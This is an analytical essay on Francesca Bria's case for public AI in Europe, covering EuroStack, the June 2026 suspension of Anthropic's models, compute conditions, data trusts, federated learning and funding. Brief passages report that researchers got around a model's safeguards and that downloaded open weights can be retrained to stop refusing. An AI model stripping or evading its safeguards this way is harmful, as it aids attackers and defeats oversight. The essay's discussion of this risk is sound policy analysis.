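# Francesca Bria on public AI: models, compute and data as public infrastructure

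## What does Francesca Bria mean by public AI, and why does she want it?

Francesca Bria is an Italian innovation economist who argues that Europe should build and govern artificial intelligence as public infrastructure, much as it does roads. Public AI here means AI whose models, computing power and data are open to all on fair terms, serve stated public goals and are subject to public control. Her main proposal for achieving this is EuroStack, a European digital infrastructure that runs from raw materials and chips to data and AI. She published the proposal in February 2025 with Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone, and has argued for it on her own before and since.

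Bria has spent much of her career in public bodies. In *Towards Sovereign AI* (2023), she recalls her time as chief technology officer of Barcelona, when the city created platforms for citizen participation that now have users around the world. She launched DECODE, an EU project on data sovereignty, and was president of Italy's National Innovation Fund, a public venture capital investor. According to the biography in her *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026), she is an honorary professor at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP), which the economist Mariana Mazzucato founded, and a senior fellow at Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, where she leads the EuroStack Initiative. She also heads the innovation agency of the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, according to the author's note to her *Reclaiming Europe’s Digital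 Sovereignty*.

### The stack

A stack is the set of layers of technology that a digital service rests on, each depending on those below it. Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025), in *EuroStack*, count seven, from the bottom up:

1. Resources: critical minerals, energy and skilled labour.
2. Chips: processors, memory and the graphics processors that AI runs on.
3. Networks: cell towers, fibre and undersea cables.
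4. Connected devices, from phones to industrial sensors.
5. Cloud infrastructure: data storage and computing power.
6. Software: operating systems, applications and security tools.
7. Data and AI.

A hospital might use an AI model to summarise patient notes. The model reaches the hospital through software and runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips that very few factories can make, from minerals that very few countries refine. However good the model is, the cloud company can raise its price, change its terms or end the service. If the model's developer closes down, the cloud company loses only one customer. Because the model depends on the infrastructure beneath it far more than the infrastructure depends on the model, a plan about AI begins with lithium and undersea cables.

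Control of a lower layer matters even more when its owner also competes in a higher one. In her October 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute's *A Public-Interest Digital Industrial Strategy*, Bria objects to companies that own both the cloud and the AI applications running on it, because they can set the terms on which rivals reach the market.

Bria concedes that this control is not total. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model reportedly trained with less than $6 million of computing. She takes this as evidence that efficient algorithms can partly make up for restricted access to chips.

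### The argument and its evidence

Bria argues that Europe needs its own digital infrastructure, run as a public good. She says that Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology, and that a few firms, mostly American, control the compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), the cloud services and the data, leaving those services exposed to foreign laws and sanctions. In her view, regulation restrains the firms but doesn't change who owns the infrastructure.

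The 80% figure is the least reliable number in Bria's case. In the AI Now Institute chapter, she applies it to digital "services and products" and cites a 2024 European Commission report on the EU's digital targets. Four months later, Bria and colleagues apply it to "digital technologies", and elsewhere to infrastructure and technologies together. They cite the 2024 competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Neither text explains whether the figure counts spending, products or suppliers. It is probably a reliable sign of heavy dependence but not a reliable measure of it.

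The EuroStack report's narrower figures support the argument better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold almost 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure market, while the largest European provider holds 2%. European firms account for 7% of the world's research spending in software and internet technology, compared with 71% for American firms. Europe uses about 20% of the world's microchips and makes 9%.

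Some of the other numbers should be treated with caution. According to the report, the United States has produced 70% of foundation models since 2017 and China 15%, but both shares come from a 2023 German study that predates the models now in use. The report's shares of electronics research (12% for the EU, 40% for the United States, 19% each for China, Japan and South Korea) add up to 109%. The cloud figures are still enough to support the claim that a few foreign firms dominate.

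The legal claim covers two powers, the first of which is access to data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are. In 2024 Bria wrote that the act "could mandate data access without European consent"; by 2026 she was stating without qualification that it requires companies to hand the data over. The earlier wording is more accurate, because the authorities need a warrant or another legal order in each case.

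The other power is to cut off a service. Bria's example is the International Criminal Court, where, she writes, Microsoft blocked the prosecutor's email account after US sanctions. She links the Danish government's decision to phase out Microsoft services to this episode. But she gives no source for her account, which is disputed, and the case is weak evidence by itself. Four months after her brief appeared, the US government's actions provided a far better documented example.

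### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department sent the order in a letter, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

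Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, who were not the order's target. Its other models kept working. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had triggered the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to both models returned on July 1.

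ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency, was among the users cut off, and Brussels had to open talks with the White House to get access back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* said it made the American "kill switch" real. The law scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, instead reads the order as a response to a security worry, perhaps a disproportionate one, and denies that it was a deliberate move against Europe.

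Christakis may well be right about the motive, but Bria's argument depends only on the ability to cut Europe off at short notice, which the order demonstrated. Keeping European data in European data centres, a popular remedy, would not have helped, because the order applied based on the user's nationality, regardless of where the server was. The damage was modest, since the order affected only two models for less than three weeks and older ones remained available. A similar order against a cloud provider would be much worse, because every model and application on that cloud would stop. Bria seems to have made no public comment on the episode.

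### Why rules and rival suppliers do not satisfy her

Bria wrote in November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, that regulating the power of large technology companies was not enough. The 2026 brief adds that regulating has become risky. In December 2025 the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's Digital Services Act.

The claim that "regulation does not change ownership" holds for the AI Act and privacy law, but not for competition law, which can force a company to sell part of its business. Bria's 2024 chapter itself asks for a structural separation between cloud infrastructure and AI applications. Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* criticizes the European Commission's June 2026 Tech Sovereignty Package on similar grounds, arguing that investment will fall short unless Europe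 also curbs market concentration. Breaking up an American cloud company would help with prices and fair access, but the resulting companies would still be American and subject to American law.

Bria could make a similar reply to those who would rather Europe buy from a range of suppliers. *To Save Europe's AI Future, Choose Openness Over Protectionism*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, argues that having several foreign vendors compete for European business is safer than depending on any single supplier, even a European one. That protects Europe well if a company fails or overcharges, but poorly against a government with authority over most of the vendors. CEPA makes a stronger point that Bria would agree with, which is that open-source systems are hard to shut down because nobody owns them. This is true whether or not the developer is European.

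The argument therefore establishes that Europe needs some AI that Washington cannot switch off. A privately owned European company with a closed model and its own data centres could supply that, so the case for making it *public* needs a different argument.

### European or public?

Bria does not define public AI in *Towards Sovereign AI*, in the 2024 chapter or in the 2026 brief. For a definition one has to go to her allies. Alek Tarkowski of the Open Future Foundation and Felix Sieker of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that commissioned the EuroStack report, both contributed to that report, and they have a test of their own. In *Public AI* it has three parts:

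- **Access.** Anyone can use the components, which are open, transparent, interoperable and open to audit.
- **Public goals.** The system serves stated public purposes and supports other activities that benefit the public.
- **Public control.** Democratic bodies oversee, fund or produce the infrastructure, and there are ways to decide collectively and to hold someone to account.

The labels here follow the newer wording in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Public AI*; the earlier text uses the terms attributes, functions and control. Tarkowski and Sieker describe six levels of publicness, from commercial services with some public attributes to a fully public stack. They expect most projects to keep depending on commercial chips and clouds, and see more room for public provision in data and models.

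The test does not mention Europe. Mistral, a French company, releases models openly, so it partly meets the criterion of access, but it remains a private firm without public control. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also releases open models, and a European laboratory that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own machines if the institute closes. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a research centre that also publishes models, comes closest to being both European and public.

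In her texts, Bria tends to call for both European control and openness. The principles of the EuroStack report include European jurisdiction over critical infrastructure, less reliance on proprietary technology, and data as "a common good". These principles conflict when a public body has to choose between a closed European product and an open foreign one. Under the report's "Europe-first" rule, the body would have to buy the European product, with exceptions allowed only after an assessment of the risks to strategic autonomy. On access, the three-part test favours the open product.

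The Bertelsmann Stiftung, one of Bria's allies, warns that if publicly funded computing centres, models and datasets mainly serve proprietary systems, Europe will have paid for infrastructure that others control. Openness alone does not solve this problem. Raegan MacDonald of AspirationTech argued in a discussion recorded in Open Future's *Public AI and Europe’s Digital Sovereignty* that public AI means very little if communities cannot challenge decisions about how it is used.

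Bria and colleagues want Europe to be a global leader in technology within ten years, whereas *Public AI* rejects the aim of competing with commercial systems. It also asks governments to move beyond "sovereign AI" strategies that treat the field as a contest between nations.

### From digital commons to global public goods

The balance between the two aims has shifted over time. The EuroStack report traces the name "EuroStack" to an essay that Bria posted on Medium on December 10, 2023, "Open, Sovereign, Independent AI: Europe's Greatest Challenge?". Her *Towards Sovereign AI*, published ten days earlier, argues for sovereign AI without using the name. OpenAI had just fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Bria complained that companies were settling matters of public importance behind closed doors. She wanted AI systems run as "open digital commons" under public supervision,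 and proposed starting with a €10 billion European fund. Her complaint is an argument for public control because a closed European company would be just as unaccountable as a closed American one.

The 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, extends the programme to the chips and raw materials that digital infrastructure depends on. It compares this infrastructure to roads and electricity and argues that Europe should treat it as a set of public goods under European standards.

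The 2025 report shifts the emphasis to industry. It still discusses the commons in the chapters on data and open source, but it presents AI mostly as "sovereign AI" and justifies it on grounds of competitiveness, productivity and the gap with the United States. It proposes investing €300 billion over ten years. It is hard to tell how much of this change is Bria's own, because she had two co-authors and a long list of contributors, and a foundation commissioned the report.

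In February 2026, again writing alone, Bria argued that AI, data and compute should be *global* public goods, and that Europe should offer poorer countries an alternative to choosing between American and Chinese technology. Her paper, for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a centre-left think tank, proposes a charter on digital commons for the G20, a coalition with at least ten founding members from outside the EU, and partnership agreements with India, Brazil and an African partner. She also asks Europe to face the burden its own plans place on others. Europe has about 6% of the world's population but consumes 25-30% of the metals produced, and a sovereign European stack would need more mining in Latin America and Africa.

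Bria's most concrete proposal is a Multilateral Compute Access Facility, which would give developing countries subsidised time on powerful computers for climate modelling, health research and education. A pilot on climate modelling would involve at least five of these countries. She suggests Bologna as a possible host because it already has an Italian AI computing centre and a European weather centre. Bologna is also the capital of the region whose innovation agency she heads.

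"Public good" is a loose term here. Economists use it for things that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that are hard to keep anyone from using. A published model or dataset comes close to this definition, but supercomputer time does not, because each hour one person uses is unavailable to others. Like a hospital bed, compute can be public only through a rule about who gets it, and the brief does not specify who would write that rule for the facility.

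## What would the public models, shared compute and data commons consist of?

Bria's fullest description of the models, compute and data commons is in the EuroStack report, which she wrote with colleagues. It lists seven common services, three of which would make up a public AI system: SovereignAI for the models, SovereignCloud for the compute and DataCommons for the data. Each gets only a paragraph or two and some policy recommendations, so much of the detail on how they would work has to come from Bria's allies and from projects already under way.

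### The models

Developers would use Europe's public supercomputers to train large multilingual models for general use, while smaller models would each serve a single region or sector. Bria and colleagues expect applications to combine European technology with models available worldwide.

They want the large models to be open source "where feasible", but they don't say who would judge feasibility, so a company that prefers to keep its model closed might end up deciding. They also don't specify which parts have to be public. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and adapt the model. A fully open-source release adds the code and the data, or a full account of the data, so outsiders can check what went into the model. The licence may also permit research but forbid business use.

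Elsewhere, the report calls for open-source models and datasets for European languages without that qualification. Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* goes further and calls for terms that leave users free to use, study, modify and share the models.

Full openness is possible for a small model. On December 3, 2026, OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released Prelude 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The consortium published the weights, training data, code and training logs under a licence that allows commercial use, according to *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026). For larger models, the obstacles are probably more legal and commercial than technical. A developer may have no right to republish its training text, or may want to sell the model.

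Patient records are a harder case because a model can memorise some of its training data, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to extract it. A closed model is probably the right choice for these records, and it would be better to name such exceptions than to cover them with "where feasible".

Bria and colleagues also propose a public AI marketplace, where small businesses, cultural institutions and media organisations could find AI tools. EuroHPC, the joint European undertaking that buys and runs public supercomputers, would supply the computing power for training. The training data would be in the public domain or carry a CC0 notice, by which a rights holder gives up all claims to a work. This would avoid most copyright disputes but exclude most recent books and journalism, because European copyright generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The recommendation does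 not specify who would run the marketplace or which tools it would admit.

Bria gives PD12M, a set of 12.4 million public-domain images with captions, as an example of suitable data in her chapter of *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (2024), a collection by Bria, Johnny Ryan and others for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies. PD12M is a respectable size for a dataset with so few legal problems, but early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion drew on a collection of about two billion images.

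### Open models and attackers

Anyone can download an open model, including attackers. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can refuse a request, watch for abuse and close an account. Someone with the weights on their own computer faces none of these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in attacks by people using AI tools. Some of them relied on cheap open models and others on illicitly resold access to models, so keeping the weights secret makes misuse harder but does not end it.

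Bria does not answer this objection in the EuroStack report's recommendations on AI or in her 2024 chapter. Supporters of open models have a general reply, found in the European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*, that transparency supports safer AI. This is reasonable when it comes to finding faults, because outside researchers can examine an open model more closely. But transparency doesn't help much once they have found one, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

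A better reply would be that attackers can already download capable Chinese models, so a European open model adds to the danger only if it is better than those at something harmful, or easier to turn to harmful use. That makes the small, specialised models easy to defend. The reply is weaker for a European flagship meant to match the best in the world, because the closer it gets to that goal, the more likely it is to surpass the Chinese models at something harmful.

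Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Bria's case for European control rests on having AI that Washington cannot switch off, but nobody can withdraw a model that is beyond anyone's power to switch off. A public funder can still require tests for dangerous abilities before release. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open ones, to assess and reduce systemic risks.

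### Compute and the conditions on its use

Training a model and running it need different machines. A supercomputer works through large jobs from a queue, which suits training. A hospital's tool for summarising notes has to respond within seconds at any hour, so it should run on a cloud. Bria and colleagues therefore want to adapt public supercomputers to AI and connect them with mid-sized data centres in a single cloud under European jurisdiction. The cloud would be federated, meaning separate providers would keep their own data centres but use common interfaces, so customers could move their data and software between them.

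In another chapter of the 2024 collection, Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch ask what the public should get in return for funding such machines. They propose "conditional computing", in which governments attach conditions both when they buy AI hardware and when they let others use it. Bria, Timmers and Gernone adopted the term in the EuroStack report two months later, mainly to describe conditions on buying hardware.

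The main target there is Nvidia. Many AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which works only with Nvidia's chips, so changing supplier can mean rewriting code. Ferrari and colleagues point to LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland that uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD and supports AMD's open-source alternative, ROCm. LUMI is good evidence that a large public machine can do without CUDA, but weaker evidence for tender conditions, because the chapter quotes no clause that demanded open software. AMD is also an American company, so buying from it doesn't protect against an order from the US government.

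Ferrari and colleagues describe the EU as a major buyer with considerable market power, which seems optimistic. Bria and colleagues contrast €750 million of European investment with data centre projects by Microsoft and OpenAI worth $100 billion. A customer of that size can ask Nvidia for open standards, but Nvidia can refuse without losing much business.

Governments have more leverage when they own the machines, since a developer who wants free computing time has to accept their terms. Without terms, the public may get little back. Mistral ran early experiments on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, and later moved its training to CoreWeave, an American cloud provider.

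The terms have become stricter since. In a 2024 competition, four start-ups shared 8 million hours of processor time on LUMI and Leonardo. The organisers expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to LUMI, so a winner could keep its model closed. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission and EuroHPC launched in February 2026, removed that option. It offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing resources for a year. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

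- The model must have at least 400 billion parameters.
- Its weights and architecture must be open.
- It must comply fully with the AI Act.
- Participants must be established in the EU and under EU control, with a private company in the lead.

In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). According to 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026), the consortium plans a model with about 500 billion parameters and expects to release it in 2027. Nobody can tell whether the rule has worked until the model is released.

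The conditions do not explicitly require the winner to publish its training data, so the model could turn out to be open-weight rather than fully open-source, the term the Commission uses. They also don't cover where the finished model will run. Europe could train a model on Leonardo or LUMI, and Amazon, Google or Microsoft could then earn the money from running it. FES, Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, calls this "handover blindness". Openness makes this harder to prevent, because American cloud companies can download the weights too. A rule could at least require the winner to offer the model on a European cloud as well.

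In the planned AI gigafactories, which are much larger computing centres, funders get computing time in proportion to their contributions, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* Public bodies, industrial users on EU-funded research projects and smaller companies have priority. This priority depends on the type of user and does not by itself require anyone to make the results open.

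### Data trusts and contract clauses

A data commons is a pool of data that is "collectively stewarded and governed", in the words of Open Future's *European Data Union Strategy consultation response* (2025). Bria's allies want one because owners are increasingly locking away high-quality datasets, a trend the Bertelsmann Stiftung calls "data winters".

The DataCommons in the EuroStack plan only partly fits that definition. It includes Catena-X and Manufacturing-X, where manufacturers and their suppliers exchange industrial data while keeping control of it, an arrangement closer to a club than a commons. Bria and colleagues also suggest evaluating preferential access to large European datasets for European innovators, which is in some tension with the idea of data as a common good. The plan's proposals for public-interest data fit better. They include a health data commons for genomics research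 and a cities data commons for local services.

The proposal would create EU-wide data trusts to manage public-interest data. A data trust is an independent body that looks after data on behalf of the people or organisations it comes from, and decides who may use it and for what. A trust might give air-quality readings and hospital admissions data to a university studying asthma, but not to an insurer that would use them to set premiums. How the trusts would work in practice depends largely on who appoints the trustees and who can overrule them, which the proposal does not specify.

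A trust can get data to manage through public contracts. When a city pays a company to run its buses, the company learns where and when people travel, and it may keep that data to itself. A data-sharing clause requires the company to give the data to the city in a usable form. Bria and colleagues also want contracts to specify how suppliers may use data to train AI models.

Health and location data need more care than bus timetables. A few time-stamped locations are often enough to single out one person, even after someone has removed the names, and a genome also reveals something about the person's relatives. Bria and colleagues call for a series of safeguards:

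- An assessment of the likely effects before organisations in different sectors share data.
- A limit on the data to what the purpose requires.
- Strict access controls, and records that let auditors check who used what.
- Public reporting, and legal protection against unauthorised monitoring or profiling.

These are sensible but mostly standard practice, and European data protection law already requires several of them. The difficult cases are those where a legitimate public purpose conflicts with a person's privacy, and there it matters more who decides.

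### Barcelona and Hamburg

Barcelona tried several of these ideas while Bria was its chief technology officer. The clearest success is Decidim, an open-source platform for public participation that the city launched in 2016. About 40,000 people helped draft the city's strategic plan, with more than 10,000 proposals.

DECODE, which ran from 2017 to 2019, tested tools that let people decide who could use their data. In one Barcelona pilot, residents could sign a petition by proving they lived in the city without revealing who they were. In another, they chose how to share readings from sensors in their homes. The pilots were small and ended with the project, but developers kept working on some of the software.

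The city also wrote data clauses into its contracts. Bria said in 2018 that one large contract required Vodafone to give the city machine-readable data every month. So a big supplier will accept such a clause, at least when the contract is valuable enough. Whether residents gained anything depends on what the city then did with the data.

Bria later worked on The New Hanse, a project in Hamburg that explored how the city could use data from services such as shared scooters and bicycles. In her 2024 chapter, she cites the project's advice that cities put data-sharing clauses in public contracts, but she names no contract that Hamburg changed or service that improved as a result.

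City data has little in common with the data that large language models need. Prelude 9B, a small model by current standards, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Faisal reports that about 80% of them were English text, mathematics and computer code. Scooter trips and noise readings are mostly numbers about one place, which could help a model forecast traffic but would be almost useless for training a language model. Even Barcelona's 10,000 proposals, at 100 words each, would total a million words, roughly a ten-millionth of Prelude's training data.

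The two cities therefore offer evidence about how to govern data, but very little about how to supply a large model with it. The contract clauses might be more useful to AI developers if governments applied them to publishers, broadcasters and archives that receive public money.

### Training without moving the records

Health data is a better match for the specialised models in Bria's plan, and Bria and colleagues give a fictional example in the EuroStack report. Maria, a product manager at a biotech company in Ljubljana, is developing a drug with teams in Bologna and Finland. She uses a digital identity wallet to access genomic datasets in several countries and runs simulations on Leonardo and LUMI. An AI system then looks for genetic markers across the datasets without transferring the raw data, and a healthcare provider in Denmark pilots the drug. The story illustrates the plan but isn't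 evidence that the system works.

The method behind it, federated learning, trains one model on data held in several places by exchanging model updates instead of the data. It usually works like this:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records, which changes the model's parameters.
3. Each site sends back the new parameters, along with the number of records it used.
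4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving more weight to sites with more records.
5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the process repeats, often for many rounds.

Suppose that Ljubljana has 1,000 records, Bologna 3,000 and the Finnish site 6,000. After training, one parameter has the value 0.2 in Ljubljana, 0.4 in Bologna and 0.5 in Finland. Of the 10,000 records, the sites hold 10%, 30% and 60%, so the new value is:

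0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = **0.44**

A simple average would give about 0.37. The coordinator also takes a weighted average for every other parameter, and there may be millions or billions of them. The weighting makes sense if patients are similar everywhere. If a genetic variant is common in Slovenia and rare in Finland, the Finnish records can outweigh the Slovenian ones, and the shared model may work badly for the patients in Ljubljana.

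The example is unclear about what the supercomputers are for. In federated learning, the heavy computing happens where the records are, and averaging the results takes very little. A hospital that keeps its records on site therefore needs powerful machines of its own, because Leonardo could only do the training if the records were sent there. The supercomputers could still simulate how a drug binds to a protein, which requires no patient data, and this may be their intended use.

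Records can be exposed even if they stay in place, because each site's update depends on them. An attacker who sees an update from a small batch of records can search for the data that would have produced it, and sometimes recovers a close copy of the records. The attacker may also be able to work out that a particular person was in the training data, which reveals the person's diagnosis if the study covers only patients with one disease.

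Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the coordinator. The sites agree on random numbers that add up to zero, and each adds its own to its contribution before sending it. With the random numbers 5, −2 and −3, the three contributions above become 5.02, −1.88 and −2.70. Each number is meaningless by itself, but the total is still 0.44. The protection fails if two of the three sites work together, because they can subtract their own contributions from the total to find the third.

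Even a correct total can reveal something about the people whose data it includes. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how far any one person's record can change the result and then adding random noise, so that the outcome would be almost equally likely without that person. In the basic version, including or removing one person can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where epsilon (ε) is an adjustable parameter. A smaller epsilon means better privacy but more noise, which is particularly damaging when the dataset is small or the disease is rare.

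Training on local data without moving it is not enough to ensure compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation, although Bria and colleagues write that it is. The regulation also covers what a hospital does with patient data on its own computers, so each hospital still needs a legal basis for the training. The model updates may also count as personal data if someone can trace them back to a patient.

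## How does mission-oriented economics lead to public AI, and who would pay and decide?

The models, computers and data trusts in Bria's plan would need a lot of public money. Much of the economic case for spending it comes from Mariana Mazzucato, whose institute, the IIPP, supported the EuroStack report. Fausto Gernone, one of the report's three lead authors, works on digital markets at the IIPP. Mazzucato endorsed the report in its opening pages, but added that "ambitious investments must come with bold conditionalities", meaning terms attached to public money, such as open access or a share of the returns.

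### Markets that governments make

Mazzucato thinks governments create and shape markets as well as stepping in when they fail. Textbook economics describes the second role, such as taxing pollution or paying for research that no company would fund, but in her view this leaves out much of what governments have done for technology. In her 2025 essay for PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Resisting digital feudalism*, she points out that DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the early internet and the US Navy paid for GPS, and the markets followed.

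She also argues that if the public takes the risk, it should share the reward. Suppose a public fund puts €10 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and one grows to be worth €1 billion. If the money was a grant, the fund has spent €100 million and the owners keep the gain, apart from tax. If the fund took and kept 10% of the shares in each company, its stake in the successful one is worth €100 million, enough to fund ten more start-ups.

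Mazzucato disputes the usual argument that taxes already give the public its share, arguing that the companies that gained most from public research have often avoided paying them. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, accept that knowledge spreading to others can count as a return, provided intellectual property rights are not too strong or too broad. This matters for public AI because an openly published model can give the public a return even if it earns the fund no money.

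In mission-oriented economics, the government sets a goal and steers investment, purchasing and regulation towards it, but leaves the method open, as NASA did with many of the technical problems of the moon landing. In *Policy with a Purpose*, Mazzucato (2024) argues that governments should "pick the willing", meaning companies committed to the goal, rather than favour particular sectors or technologies.

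EuroStack fits this description only loosely, because digital sovereignty has no obvious endpoint and Bria and her colleagues often specify the method. They favour RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, and SCION, a way of routing internet traffic. They also want half the processors in critical infrastructure and public administration to be European-made by 2030. A model that safely summarises patient notes in all 24 official EU languages would be a clearer mission.

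### Applying the theory to AI

Mazzucato and Gernone (2024), in *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, argue that a technology's design largely determines who can use it and who benefits. The internet's public funders helped make it a neutral network on which anyone could build. The American telephone network developed under a private monopoly, AT&T, which in 1955 persuaded the regulator to ban a device that reduced noise on telephone receivers. They fear that AI will develop as the telephone network did if a few companies control its design. They want governments to invest alongside companies and require openness and profit-sharing in return.

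The internet is a mixed precedent, though, because its open design did not stop Google and Amazon from becoming gatekeepers, as the essay itself describes. Mazzucato calls the result "digital feudalism", in which platforms collect rents (income from controlling access) from the users and businesses that depend on them. Like Bria, she stresses that AI depends on the cloud, since even a model that cost nothing to build would have to run there.

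None of this requires the public to own or run AI. Private companies working under strict conditions would satisfy most of the 2024 essay's requirements. Mazzucato went further in 2025, when she named EuroStack as one possible way to govern cloud computing, chips, AI and data as public goods. In *Governing AI for the public interest* (Arab News, 2025), she and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, urged Britain to build public AI infrastructure on the EuroStack model. They proposed a windfall tax on AI platforms to help pay for open-source AI, but did not insist on replacing everything the large technology companies own. The theory supports giving the public a say in AI, but how much of it the public should own is a separate political choice.

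### Conditions for a publicly backed AI company

Mazzucato and Rodrik use "condition" to mean a requirement that a company do something the public support does not already encourage. Requiring a company that receives free computing time to publish the models it trains is a condition, but requiring it to train more models is not, because the free computing time will already lead it to do so. The conditional computing described earlier is one application of this idea.

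Suppose an EU fund gives a company €200 million to build an AI model for hospitals. Mazzucato and Rodrik's four main types of condition might then work like this:

| Type | Possible term for the company | Precedent in their paper |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Publish the model, or sell it to public hospitals at cost | AstraZeneca agreed to supply the Oxford vaccine without profit during the pandemic |
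| Directionality | Pass safety tests in every official EU language | Germany's KfW bank cancelled more of a building loan if the building was more energy-efficient |
| Profit-sharing | Pay the fund 5% of profits, or give it shares | Israel collects royalties on research grants when the product makes money |
| Reinvestment | Spend profits on research and training instead of share buybacks | The US CHIPS Act restricts buybacks by the chipmakers it supports |

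Fair access and shared rewards can conflict. If the company publishes its model, competitors can offer it cheaply, and 5% of a small profit won't bring in much. Bria and colleagues ask for fair access, reinvestment, data sovereignty and shared risks and rewards, but do not rank them. Access should probably come first for public AI.

The fund would also have to decide which terms are negotiable, who bears the losses and how to check compliance. If it asks for an open model, it should say whether releasing the weights is enough. Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation. They describe how governments have used conditions but do not try to establish how much difference the conditions made.

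There is some evidence that such conditions have drawbacks. Schmitz, in *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, examines a European scheme for large industrial projects that often have to go beyond the global state of the art. This rule can exclude the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, one of the companies best able to help, because it has strategic reasons not to build a more advanced factory in Europe than at home. Some companies also keep their projects just below €50 million, the level at which they might have to repay money. Schmitz recommends milestones and later review where the technology is uncertain. For example, the hospital company could receive its €200 million in four parts, each after a successful test.

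### What €300 billion would buy

The money would come through a European Sovereign Tech Fund. Bria and colleagues want it to start with €10 billion and reach €150 billion over five years and €300 billion over ten. That averages €30 billion a year, which is about 0.17% of the EU's annual output of roughly €18 trillion, or about €67 per resident.

Europe could afford this, but it is not much money for a whole stack. Intel's planned chip factory in Germany would have cost €30 billion, as much as the fund would spend in an average year. According to the EuroStack report, American investment in AI start-ups alone came to €62.5 billion in 2023.

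The Chamber of Progress, an American trade group whose corporate backers have included Amazon, Apple and Google, puts the cost of EuroStack at more than €5 trillion, about 17 times the €300 billion figure. The group's backers would lose business to a European stack, so they have an interest in a high estimate. But the €300 billion is best read as a spending target, not a detailed costing. It appears to extend the Draghi report's estimate that Europe needs another €150 billion for digital technology between 2025 and 2030. It would pay for selected alternatives to American technology rather than a replacement for all of it.

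Bria and colleagues would raise the money from member states, the European Investment Bank, national development banks, institutional investors and private capital. They do not say how much should be public, although that share would greatly affect who has control. They praise an earlier EU investment fund that used €35 billion of public money to generate over €500 billion in total. At that ratio, roughly 15 to 1, raising €300 billion would take about €20 billion of public money. Private investors would supply most of the rest and expect a return, which open models and data commons seldom provide.

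Jan Krewer of Open Future, which commented on parts of the EuroStack report before publication, doubts that private and public money are interchangeable. He also asks whether one fund can handle both risky research and the upkeep of public services. The two seem to need different managers, because a fund for chip start-ups should expect many of them to fail, while a digital identity system has to be reliable. Part of the first €10 billion would come from existing EU programmes rather than new money.

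Bria and colleagues justify the fund largely by Europe's shortage of venture capital. In an interview with Andor (2026) in *Economics on the left side*, Mazzucato criticises the assumption that Europe "just" needs more venture capital, and points to the US Department of Defense, whose purchases help start-ups grow.

### Purchases and public shareholdings

EuroStack would create demand through a Europe-first purchasing rule. The rule would be "comply-or-explain", so public bodies would have to justify any exception. The aim is for EU-based providers to receive half of public cloud spending by 2030. Governments would also commit €500 million a year to European cloud services for five to seven years, or €2.5-3.5 billion in total.

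The rule's strength depends on who judges the explanations. If a ministry only has to write that the American service is better, little will change. The definition of "EU-based" matters too, because Amazon and Microsoft have European subsidiaries. Counting them would make the target easy to reach without reducing exposure to American law. Even under a strict definition, a closed European service would count fully toward the target.

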